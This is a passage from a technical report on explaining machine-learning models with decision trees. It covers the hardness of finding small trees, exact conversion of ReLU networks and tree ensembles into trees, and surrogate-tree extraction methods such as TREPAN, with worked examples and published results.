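where all binary instances are equally likely. The reason is that the model's output can change only if the tree's output changes too, or if the tree is wrong about the original or the altered instance. Suppose an investigator redraws features with probability 0.05 and the output changes in 45% of trials. For a surrogate with 95% fidelity, 0.45 can't exceed 0.05 · log₂ s + 0.10, so log₂ s is at least 7 and the surrogate needs at least 128 leaves. A thousand trials take two thousand queries and give the 45% figure to within about three percentage points.

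The same paper describes a procedure that distinguishes models close to some s-leaf tree from models far from every tree of a certain larger size. The number of queries grows only with powers of log s and 1/ε, and with the logarithm of the number of features. But the larger size is s raised to a power on the order of (log s)²/ε³. For 32 leaves and ε = 0.1, even with a hidden constant of 1, that size is more leaves than the full tree has for any model with fewer than 125,000 binary features. So the procedure can't give a useful estimate for an ordinary model, while the noise measurement can.

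### Finding the smallest tree when it exists

A small tree may exist and still be hard to find. For models with few features the search is manageable. An investigator queries every instance and then works out the smallest tree for each subfunction, starting from the smallest subfunctions. A constant subfunction needs one leaf. For any other subfunction g,

L(g) = the minimum over features i of [L(g with i = 0) + L(g with i = 1)].

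In the loan model, each of the two subfunctions left after check 1 needs three leaves, six in total. Each feature can be fixed to 0, fixed to 1 or left free, so n features give 3^n subfunctions. Fifteen binary features mean 32,768 queries and about 14 million subfunctions, which an ordinary computer can handle. Thirty features mean about 2 × 10^14 subfunctions. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) report in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that no known algorithm improves on this kind of exponential growth if the tree must be the smallest possible.

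*Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) concerns identifying an unknown item from a list, using a given set of yes/no tests and as few of them as possible on average, as *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (Adler and Heeringa, 2005) describes it. Every item has its own leaf, so all solutions have the same number of leaves and only the path lengths differ. The paper is often cited for the difficulty of finding small trees, which is a different problem. The blog post *Decision Tree* summarises the proof, which uses tests of the form "is it one of these three?". Finding the tree with the fewest tests on average would settle whether some of the triples cover every item exactly once, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

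The distinction matters because a simple rule gives a reasonably good approximation for the identification problem. Adler and Heeringa proved that always choosing the test that splits the remaining items most evenly produces a tree whose average path is at most ln n + 1 times the shortest possible for n items, or about eight times for 1,000 items. Hancock and colleagues, and later Alekhnovich and colleagues, had already shown that a similar guarantee is unlikely for finding the smallest tree that separates positive from negative examples.

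Zantema and Bodlaender proved that finding the smallest decision tree equivalent to a given one is NP-hard. Sieling proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size. So someone who converts a model into an exact tree with a million leaves can't count on software to find an equivalent tree with 50 leaves, even if one exists.

**Algorithms that allow some error.** In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published an algorithm that learns from random examples drawn from any distribution. If some tree with s leaves fits the model exactly, the algorithm finds an accurate tree in time n^O(log s). This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than 2^n. The exponent is logarithmic because one of the two branches at each node has at most half of the leaves, so a path can enter the smaller branch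 at most log₂ s times. However, the tree the algorithm returns can also have n^O(log s) leaves, which may be far more than s.

The faster algorithm, by Blanc and colleagues, returns a tree with at most s leaves. It runs in almost polynomial time, n^O(log log n), when s is comparable to n and the error is moderate. It needs queries and assumes that all binary instances are equally likely. If n and s are both 1,000 and the hidden constants are 1, the slower algorithm takes about 10^30 steps and the faster one about 10^10.

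The saving comes from considering fewer features at each node. The influence of a feature is the probability that redrawing it changes the output. Blanc and colleagues prove that any tree with s leaves can be pruned of every test on a feature whose influence is below a threshold τ, with an error of at most τ · log₂ s. The influences of all the features in such a tree add up to at most log₂ s, so no more than (log₂ s)/τ features can reach the threshold. For 1,024 leaves and an error of 0.1, the algorithm has to consider at most 1,000 features for each test, however many the model has.

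Real applicants aren't evenly spread over all combinations of features. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) builds on this algorithm, adding a test of whether the instances are suitable for a guarantee that assumes all combinations are equally likely. With this test, the running time is again quasi-polynomial, (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)).

Some of the computation is needed only because the output must be a tree. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), when all instances are equally likely, an algorithm that can make queries can approximate any s-leaf tree in polynomial time if its output doesn't have to be a tree. The known methods return the sign of a polynomial, which is accurate but gives the reader no path of decisions to follow.

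**Limits on what queries can achieve.** *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) showed that queries don't make the smallest tree easy to find under every distribution, as researchers had long hoped, even if the tree may have a small constant error. The proof starts from a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, and defines a model with one feature per point. The model outputs 1 when exactly two features are 1 and a line joins their points. For an enlarged version of this model, the size of the smallest tree closely tracks the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line, and finding that set is NP-hard. Anyone with the list of lines can answer queries to the model, so the difficulty can't come from a lack of information about it.

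That result concerned trees of exactly the smallest size. In their 2024 paper on approximation, Koch and colleagues extended it to trees within any constant factor of the smallest. They take the parity of the outputs of r independent copies of the model, which multiplies the tree sizes, just as the parity of n two-leaf trees needs a tree with 2^n leaves. A 1% difference in size becomes a factor of two after 70 copies. Both results are for worst-case distributions, so they don't contradict the faster algorithm for equally likely instances. Whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists in that easier setting is still a central open problem.

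**Limits on learning from past decisions.** An investigator who has only a file of examples faces stronger limits. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a tree even slightly more accurate than a coin toss for every distribution, even when a small tree fits the examples perfectly. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) covers finding the smallest tree that fits a given list of examples. In the worst case, again under a standard assumption, the time must grow like the size of the data raised to a power proportional to the size of the tree, even if every feature has only two values.

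*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can learn every n-leaf tree over n features from random examples in time n^o(log n/(log log n)²), even if it may return any kind of predictor instead of a tree. The assumption is that noisy linear equations are very hard to tell from random ones. This is a strong form of the learning with errors assumption, on which much of modern cryptography depends. The 1989 algorithm already comes close to this limit, so if the assumption holds, there is little room for improvement from random examples alone.

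These hardness results are about the worst case, so they don't show that a given lender's model has a tree that is hard to find. Common software usually builds trees greedily, choosing the best-looking test at each node. In *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on the size of the tree built by a greedy method that always splits on the most influential feature, provided the features are independent. If the best tree has depth D and an average path of Δ tests, the limit grows exponentially with Δ · D, so it is much lower when only a few instances take the best tree's long paths.

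The limit is still far too loose to predict the tree's size. For a model whose best tree is a full one with 16 leaves, the limit is about 10^23 leaves at an error of 0.1. It is more useful to grow a tree greedily to, say, 50 leaves and measure its fidelity on fresh queries. If the fidelity is high, a readable surrogate exists, but if it is low, a better 50-leaf tree may still exist unless the noise measurement has ruled it out.

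## Converting a model into an exact tree

The conversions in this section require the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so someone who can only query the model can't use these methods. They suit an owner, or an auditor with full access, who can see the parameters but can't understand the model from them. For neural networks and collections of decision trees, the parameters make it possible to build an exact tree without trying every instance.

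### From neurons to tests

A neural network passes an instance through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, and in each state its output is a linear function of its inputs.

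Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, turns each neuron's on/off state into a test. Take a network with two features, x and y, two neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

a = ReLU(x + 2y − 1)
b = ReLU(x − y)
c = ReLU(3a − 2b + 0.5)

The root of the tree tests whether x + 2y − 1 > 0, and the next level tests whether x − y > 0. The two answers determine which formulas to use for a and b, so the total for c also becomes a formula in x and y.

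| a | b | Total for c |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | x + 8y − 2.5 |
| on | off | 3x + 6y − 2.5 |
| off | on | −2x + 2y + 0.5 |
| off | off | 0.5 |

On each branch, the next test checks whether that branch's total is positive. When a and b are both off, the total is always 0.5, so c is on and needs no test. For deeper networks, the conversion repeats this step for every layer. Once a path has fixed the state of every neuron, the network's output is a single linear function of the features, and the leaf stores that function. If the network is a classifier, a few more tests compare the classes' formulas to find which gives the largest value.

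With one test per hidden neuron, a network with n hidden neurons gives a tree of depth n with 2^n leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 filters, which are neurons in this kind of network, already produces 2^64 branches, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

The construction also covers convolutional and recurrent networks. Aytekin extends it to every activation function, but a single neuron with a smooth activation, such as the sigmoid, needs infinitely many branches. Making the tree finite means replacing the curve with a few flat or straight pieces, which changes the model.

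In one experiment, Aytekin trained a network to compute y = x² from 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. The network had four hidden neurons with a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero, so each neuron still had two states. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many of its paths were impossible. One path, for example, required x to be both below −1.16 and at least 0.32. Removing the impossible paths left five leaves.

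| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

These formulas make the network's faults easy to find. Aytekin points out that the pieces aren't symmetric around 0, although x² is, and that the outer two pieces continue forever as straight lines. At x = 10, the network outputs about 32 instead of 100. It also outputs about −0.23 at x = 0.11, although a square can't be negative.

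### Removing impossible paths

With one feature, a person can spot a contradictory path by eye. With several features, a path is a list of linear inequalities, and it is possible only if some instance satisfies all of them. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, can settle this efficiently. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, apply the check before adding each test, so their program never builds the full tree. At each node it follows three rules:

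1. If some neuron could be either on or off for the instances that reach the node, test that neuron.
2. If every neuron's state is settled but more than one output could be the largest, compare two of the outputs.
3. Otherwise, make the node a leaf.

Their smallest example has one hidden neuron, ReLU(x₁), and chooses between three actions with scores of 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). If x₁ is negative or zero, it chooses the first action. If x₁ is positive, the program adds a test of whether x₁ exceeds 0.001, which leads to the third action if it does and the first if it doesn't. The tree has three leaves, and none contains the second action, because its score is always below the first action's.

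Chang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the size of the pruned tree. For d features, hidden layers of widths w₁, w₂ and so on, and k outputs, the number of nodes is at most a constant times

(w₁^d / d!) · (w₂^d / d!) · … · 2^k.

This is polynomial in the width of the layers, but the exponent is the number of features multiplied by the number of hidden layers. For a network with two features, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs, these terms give (32²/2)² · 2³, or about 2.1 million. The constant is unknown, so this figure indicates the scale but isn't a guaranteed maximum. The unpruned tree has 2^64 leaves even before adding the splits that compare the outputs.

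The bound is less helpful when the layers are narrow. For four features, two hidden layers of 8 neurons and two outputs, the same terms give a bound of about 117,000. An unpruned tree for that network has 65,536 leaves, or 131,072 after comparing the outputs, so the bound guarantees almost no saving from pruning.

Chang and colleagues tested the conversion on controllers for two simulated tasks. In MountainCar, which has two features, a car has to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. In CartPole, which has four, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Every conversion took less than a minute.

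The purpose was to verify the controller, meaning to prove that it achieves its goal from every starting point in a stated range. A verification program normally needs an extra variable for each neuron at every time step, while the tree's conditions involve only the features. The controller can keep running as a network, since the tree gives the same outputs.

One verification method encodes the whole run as a single logical problem. For a MountainCar network with one hidden neuron, it exceeded the time limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) on runs longer than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it stayed within the limit for runs of up to 64 steps. For CartPole, neither the network nor the tree could be verified within the limit on runs longer than 10 steps.

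A second method works through the run a step or two at a time. After each stage, it computes a box containing every state the system could have reached, then continues from that box. With this method, using the tree made verification up to 21 times as fast for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole, and the advantage grew with the number of layers. However, the tasks were small, and the MountainCar proofs covered only starting positions between −0.11 and −0.10.

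### How many leaves survive pruning

Before any output comparisons, each leaf of the pruned tree corresponds to a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network acts as a single linear function. Neighbouring leaves occasionally hold the same function, but for typical weights the numbers of leaves and regions are close. One can therefore judge whether a conversion is worth trying by estimating the number of regions.

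A network with one hidden layer is the simplest case. If it has two features, each neuron is on at one side of a straight line and off at the other. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven parts, so at least one of the eight on/off combinations is impossible. In general, m neurons and d features give

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

regions, unless the boundaries line up in some special way. The table shows the result for one layer of 100 neurons.

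| Features | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 4 | about 4.1 million |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 100 or more | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

In deeper networks, a neuron's boundary can bend wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron, which allows many more regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that the maximum number of regions typically grows exponentially with both the number of layers and the number of features.

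Typical networks stay far below that maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for random weights and constants, under reasonable conditions, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T · N)^d / d! if N is at least d, and 2^N otherwise,

where N is the total number of neurons. T depends on how steeply the neurons' totals change and how concentrated their constants are. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula.

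Along a straight line through the input space, a new region begins only where some neuron switches on or off. For one neuron to switch many times, its total must cross zero many times, which requires large or carefully coordinated weights. Random weights are rarely like this, so each neuron adds only a few regions, and the number of regions along the line grows in proportion to N. The number grows like N² in two dimensions and like N^d in d dimensions.

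The theorem doesn't rule out that training could produce the coordinated weights. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task for which extra regions are useful. The networks started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training never increased the number by more than a small factor. The same estimate gives about 2,000 regions for the network with two layers of 32 neurons, far fewer than the upper bound of 2.1 million. Comparing outputs would split some of these regions further.

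Montens measured the growth in a 2026 master's thesis from Louvain, *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*, by building pruned trees for small trained networks. With two features, the number of leaves grew roughly as N^1.98 to N^2.15, depending on the number of layers. With four features, the exponent was between 4.21 and 4.36. The fitted curves give more than 10,000 leaves for a four-feature network with only 22 neurons.

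These measurements support Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, but the thesis also gives an exact formula that can't be right. For two features and one layer of three neurons, the formula gives eight regions, but three lines can divide a plane into at most seven. For a single large layer and few features, it gives about twice the correct number.

For models with thousands of features, pruning is no longer enough. If a layer has fewer neurons than the model has features, inputs can usually fall on any combination of sides of the neurons' boundaries, so nearly every on/off pattern is possible. A first layer of 64 neurons reading a 784-pixel image therefore has about 2^64 regions, which makes the complete tree far too large to build. Hanin and Rolnick also found modest counts for networks trained on images of this size, but they counted regions only along lines and within two-dimensional slices of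 the input space.

### Turning a forest into one tree

The trees in a random forest usually compare one feature at a time with a threshold, so a single tree that exactly reproduces the forest can use the same kind of test. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) developed a method for finding the smallest such tree in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*.

They first collect every threshold that the forest uses. These thresholds divide the input space into a grid of cells, and the forest's output is constant within each cell. With nine features and five thresholds for each, there are 6^9 cells, or about 10 million. Neighbouring cells combine into larger boxes, and the minimum depth D of a tree for a box R is

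D(R) = 0 if the output is constant on R, and otherwise the minimum over thresholds of 1 + max(D(left part), D(right part)).

The program uses dynamic programming, solving each box once and storing the answer for reuse. The example above has about 8 × 10^11 boxes, so the program has to avoid solving most of them. Enlarging a box never reduces its minimum depth, so as a threshold moves to the right, the depth needed on the left never falls and the depth needed on the right never rises. This lets the program find the best threshold by repeatedly halving the range. The shortcut doesn't work for minimising the number of leaves, so that search is slower.

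Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves. Even checking that a proposed tree matches the forest is NP-hard, because a logical puzzle with m conditions can be turned into a forest. Each condition gets a small tree that votes "yes" when the condition holds, and another m − 1 trees always vote "no". The forest outputs "yes" only if all m conditions hold, so a one-leaf tree marked "no" matches the forest only if the puzzle has no solution.

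The method still worked on six real datasets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The figures below are averages over ten forests per dataset.

| Dataset | Leaves in the whole forest | Fewest leaves in an exact tree | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 23 minutes |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 47 | 37 | 0.1 s |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 | 0.2 s |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 | 0.01 s |
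| Pima (diabetes) | 54 | 170 | 18 s |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 6 s |

Only the pulsar tree is about as small as the trees in the user studies described earlier. The COMPAS and FICO trees are larger but might still be manageable, while the breast cancer tree has more than fourteen times as many leaves as its forest. The forests were also small, and Vidal and colleagues grouped continuous features into ten ranges, which limits the number of thresholds. In their experiments, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

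A faster version still produces an exact tree, but not necessarily the smallest one. It uses a sample of 1,000 cells to choose each test. If all the sampled cells have the same output, a solver either proves that every cell in the box has that output or finds an exception, in which case the splitting continues. On average this took 0.28 seconds instead of almost four minutes, and the trees had 20% more leaves.

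Many leaves in the exact trees cover combinations of feature values that no training example has. Some of these combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant man, but others are only rare. Vidal and colleagues removed every branch that no training example reached. In the shallowest exact trees, this reduced the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while accuracy on new data fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned tree is no longer exact, and it can be wrong about the unusual applicants for whom an exact tree would have been most useful.

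Murtovi (2025), in *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles*, converts the ensemble more directly. The program follows each path through the first tree, records the class at the leaf, and continues from the root of the second tree. After the last tree, it records the winning class. Without shortcuts, ten trees with eight leaves each would produce 8^10 paths, more than a billion. The program therefore skips any test whose answer follows from earlier ones and ends a path when one class has an unbeatable lead. It also merges identical branches, so the result is a decision diagram instead of a tree.

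Murtovi's method compiled one large forest in 20 seconds, while an earlier method took more than two hours. On average, Murtovi's method was about 20 times as fast for random forests and about 52 times as fast for boosted trees, which add up numerical scores instead of counting votes.

The diagrams can be very small. In one of Murtovi's examples, a forest of four trees for classifying irises was equivalent to its first tree, which has three leaves. But for ten sets of boosted trees, an earlier version of the method produced diagrams of 3 to about 313,000 nodes. The largest are too big for a person to read, but a computer can use them to find certificates. Once the diagram for a random forest exists, Murtovi's method finds a certificate with no unnecessary features about 7,300 times as fast as a leading solver-based method. Because the diagram has to be compiled only once, compiling it is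 most worthwhile for an organisation that has to explain many decisions.

A forest can also be simplified exactly without turning it into one tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that removes trees and reweights the rest. A solver searches for an instance on which the old and new forests disagree, adds it as a constraint, and repeats until none exists. The smaller forest still predicts by a vote among several trees, so a reader has no single path to follow.

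### Tests on weighted sums

An exact tree for a forest keeps the forest's tests, such as "income above 30,000", so its readability depends mostly on its size. An exact tree for a neural network tests weighted sums, which are harder to read.

Weighted sums can also make a tree much smaller. The lower bounds in the previous section assume that each test examines one feature, and a weighted sum can combine many. For the majority of 51 checks, let s be the number of passes. A network with two hidden neurons can compute the answer as

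ReLU(s − 25) − ReLU(s − 26),

which is 0 for up to 25 passes and 1 for 26 or more. Its converted tree tests whether s is above 25 and then whether it is above 26. It has three leaves, compared with about 5 × 10^14 for a tree that tests one check at a time. It is also perfectly readable, because s is simply a count.

Training rarely produces such convenient sums. Montens converted a network with five hidden neurons that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. One of its tests is 0.65x − 0.79y > 0.56, and a later one is −10.28x + 8.04y > 5.67. A reader can draw these tests as lines on a plot because they use only two features. A test on a 784-pixel image can have 784 weights and can't be drawn this way. In the deeper tests, the weights also combine numbers from several layers and change from branch to branch.

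Aytekin nevertheless presents the conversion as a way to interpret neural networks and tackle their black-box nature. The evidence is two toy networks, one with a single feature and one with two. The x² network is easy to understand because testing a weighted sum of one feature amounts to applying a threshold to that feature, which is no longer true with several features. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, similarly argue that equivalent trees make a network's inner workings transparent. Every step in such a tree is visible, but anyone who has the parameters needed for the conversion can already see every weight in the original network, and seeing the weights doesn't make the network easy to understand. A surrogate tree can use simpler tests than the weighted sums in an exact tree.

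The exact tree is more useful for checking a small network than for interpreting it. It speeds up verification and shows where the network's behaviour has no support in the data. In Aytekin's two-feature example, some regions contained no training points, so the network's outputs there were extrapolation.

For a larger network, someone with the parameters can still find the leaf for one instance without building the tree. They run the network once, record which neurons are on, and multiply out the weights. This gives the exact linear function the network applies to that instance, but the function may hold only for instances very close to that one.

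## Building a smaller tree that approximates the model

When the exact tree is too large to read, or the investigator can only query the model, they can build a surrogate tree with a size limit set in advance. This is like ordinary machine learning, except that the model's outputs serve as the correct answers, and the investigator can collect as many as the query budget allows. The basic procedure has four steps.

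1. Choose a distribution of inputs that resembles the cases the explanation is for.
2. Draw samples from it and query the model for its output on each.
3. Grow a tree that reproduces those outputs, and stop at the size limit.
4. Draw fresh samples from the same distribution, query the model again, and count how often the tree agrees.

Past records are the natural starting point for step 1, but there may be too few of them. Drawing each feature separately, in proportion to how often its values occur, gives unlimited samples but also produces applicants aged 20 with 30 years of employment. The tree may then use some of its few tests on impossible applicants, and its fidelity will be measured partly on them.

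The tree has to be small enough for a reader to follow. Bastani and colleagues noticed in their user studies that people found it hard to reason with trees of more than 32 leaves.

Step 4 needs fresh samples because a tree can match the samples it grew from partly by luck. If the tree agrees with the model on 950 of 1,000 fresh samples, its fidelity is 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Someone who compares twenty trees on the same 1,000 samples should test the best one again on new samples before reporting its score.

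### TREPAN

An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. With records of 303 heart patients, for example, fewer than ten patients remain at a node after five even splits, and the choice of the next test depends on chance patterns in those few records.

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a program that avoids this shortage of data by querying the model for more wherever the tree needs it. TREPAN was designed for neural networks but uses them only as black boxes. At each node, it generates random instances that fit the answers leading there from the root, then queries the network for their outputs. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 instances, real and generated, before choosing a test. A tree with 15 tests therefore needs roughly 15,000 labelled instances, plus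 those that TREPAN uses to decide where to stop.

TREPAN expands the most promising node first. The score of a node is

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of instances that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on them. A node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. A node with a reach of only 10% but a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. The score is simply the share of all instances that the tree gets wrong at that node.

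The tree can also use "m-of-n" tests, which are true when at least m of n listed conditions hold. The whole loan model from the start of this report becomes one such test, "at least two of the three checks". To find an m-of-n test, TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For the loan model, it could go from "check 1" to "at least one of checks 1 and 2" and then to "at least two of checks 1, 2 and 3".

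TREPAN makes a node a leaf when there is high confidence that nearly all instances reaching it get the same output. Craven and Shavlik defined "nearly all" as 95%, so a leaf could still be wrong about one instance in twenty. They also limited the trees to 15 tests. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard program at the time.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Tests: C4.5 / TREPAN |
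|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were smaller than the C4.5 trees and predicted the true classes better, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. However, their tests were more complicated. The ten tests in the average protein-coding tree contained 36 conditions. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 40 neurons in a single hidden layer, so we can't infer much from these fidelity figures about how closely a 15-test tree could match a modern network.

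The promoter results also show that a surrogate can hide the model's mistakes. The network was wrong on 9.4% of the test examples, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and the two disagreed on 14.3%. With only two possible outputs, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so the tree was right and the network was wrong on about 5.7% of the examples. These examples account for more than half of the network's errors, and a reader could not find those errors by examining the tree.

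### Sampling inputs that reach a node

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can generate a 20-year-old with a 30-year career. Bastani and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data. The features are independent within each cluster, but one cluster can contain young people with short careers and another can contain older people with long ones.

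To sample inputs that reach a given node, their program first combines the tests on the path into one range per feature. If the path requires an age over 50 and later an age over 60, only the second limit matters. Suppose the resulting range for feature i runs from sᵢ to tᵢ. The program then picks cluster j with probability proportional to

φⱼ · ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where φⱼ is the cluster's share of the population, μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in that cluster, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The product is the chance that a random member of the cluster reaches the node. Finally, the program draws each feature from the chosen cluster's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the range.

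Every sample drawn this way reaches the node. An older method by Breiman and Shang draws from the whole distribution and throws away the inputs that go elsewhere. It needs about a million draws to get a thousand samples for a node that one input in a thousand reaches.

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those from CART, another standard program that learns from a fixed dataset, on 12 combinations of task and model. Their trees had higher fidelity in all 12, often by a small margin. For a forest that classified breast tumours, their tree scored 0.957 and CART's scored 0.945. For a prostate cancer forest, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818. These are F1 scores, which combine missed positives and false alarms into one number, so they don't give the percentage of cases where the tree and the forest agree.

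For the diabetes forest, the extracted tree had an AUROC of 0.94, while a rule list and an ordinary tree both scored below 0.9. AUROC here is the probability that the surrogate assigns a higher risk to a random patient the forest classifies as high-risk than to a random patient the forest classifies as low-risk. The extracted tree's fidelity kept rising as the researchers let it grow from 4 leaves to 16.

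They also proved that, with enough samples per node, the extracted tree approaches the greedy tree that unlimited data would produce, though that tree may still imitate the model poorly. Convergence was slow in practice. When the researchers extracted ten diabetes trees with 2,000 samples per node, any two trees had, on average, only 52% of their tests at matching positions in common. With 20,000 samples per node, this rose to 67%, so about a third of the tests still depended on the random draw. Before treating a particular test as important, it is worth extracting the tree several times to see whether the test recurs.

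The diabetes tree led physicians to the discovery described earlier, that unrelated diagnoses lowered the predicted risk of some older patients. Records of 9,370 patients from 375 other healthcare providers supported their explanation, so the pattern was not limited to the provider whose data had trained the forest. The correlation between abdominal pain and diabetes was close to zero across all patients (0.008) but negative among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098).

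The second model in the study was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. In theory, the cart's position along the track shouldn't affect which way to push, and the controller should treat left and right as mirror images. In the 15-node surrogate tree, position did affect the decision, and left and right were not treated as mirror images. According to the researchers, this happened because every simulation began with the cart in a similar place and the pole usually fell to the left first. A controller trained only on such starts might fail on others.

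### Where greedy growth fails

TREPAN, C4.5, CART and the program by Bastani and colleagues are all greedy, meaning they choose each test by its immediate benefit. A common measure of this benefit is the drop in Gini impurity. If a share p of the instances at a node get a positive output, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is 0 when all outputs are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

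The loan model approves four of the eight instances, so the impurity at the root is 0.5. Testing check 1 splits them into one branch with three approvals out of four and another with one out of four. Both branches have an impurity of 0.375, so the test reduces impurity by 0.125.

Suppose there are only two countries, and a model flags a card payment when the buyer and the card come from different ones. This is the parity model with two features, usually called exclusive-or. If all combinations are equally likely, half of the payments are flagged. After a test of either the buyer's country or the card's country, half of the payments in each branch are still flagged. Each test alone therefore gains exactly zero, although the two together determine the output. Bastani and colleagues' procedure stops when the best gain is zero, so with unlimited samples it would return a single leaf with 50%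 fidelity for a model whose exact tree has four leaves.

With a finite number of samples, some feature will look slightly useful by chance, and the program tests that one. If the model has 98 other features that play no role, a path will typically contain about 33 irrelevant tests before it tests one of the two countries. The program then tests the other country next, since it now separates the outputs perfectly. But a tree that deep has billions of leaves, and a 15-test limit would stop the program long before it got there.

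Looking two tests ahead would solve this example, but it would require checking 4,950 pairs of features at the root and would fail on the exclusive-or of three features. If an investigator can query the model, it is better to change one feature of an instance and see whether the output changes than to compare averages. In the payment model, changing either country always changes the output, and changing any other feature never does. Both countries therefore have high influence even though their gain is zero.

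Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, analysed a greedy method that always tests the most influential feature. If some tree with s leaves matches the model exactly and all binary instances are equally likely, the method reaches error ε with at most

s^O(log(s/ε) · log(1/ε))

leaves. They also constructed models with s-leaf trees for which the method's tree needs about s^(log s) leaves, ignoring smaller factors, so a large blow-up is sometimes unavoidable. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) notes that the need for queries severely limits this method's practical use. That is true when the aim is to learn about the world from a file of records, but someone imitating a black-box model can usually make queries.

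Standard programs that look only at averages also have a guarantee when the model is monotone, meaning its output never falls when a feature value rises. A feature's effects on different instances then can't cancel out as they do in the exclusive-or, so any feature that matters changes the average output. Blanc and colleagues proved the guarantee for CART, C4.5 and similar programs in *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020). Greedy growth comes within ε of the error of the best s-leaf tree, using about s^((log s)/ε²) leaves. Unlike the 2019 result, this doesn't require any small tree to match the model exactly.

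These bounds show which models suit greedy growth, but they are far too loose to set a size limit. For s = 16 and ε = 0.1, the monotone bound is 16^400 leaves even with a hidden constant of 1. The same paper describes monotone models that a small tree matches with 99% fidelity, but for which every greedy program of this type needs about s^(log s) leaves to do even slightly better than a coin toss. For s = 32, that is roughly 33 million leaves. A different splitting criterion is therefore worth trying after a greedy program gives a poor result. One based on noise sensitivity also handles the exclusive-or.

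### Trading size against fidelity

Another option besides greedy growth is to use an optimal-tree solver, which finds the tree of a given size that makes the fewest errors on a fixed set of labelled instances. If the labels are a model's outputs, this tree is the surrogate of that size with the highest fidelity on those instances. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, the survey cited earlier, describes two main families of solver. One writes the problem as equations and inequalities for general-purpose software to solve. The other uses dynamic programming and skips any branch that can't beat the best tree found so far.

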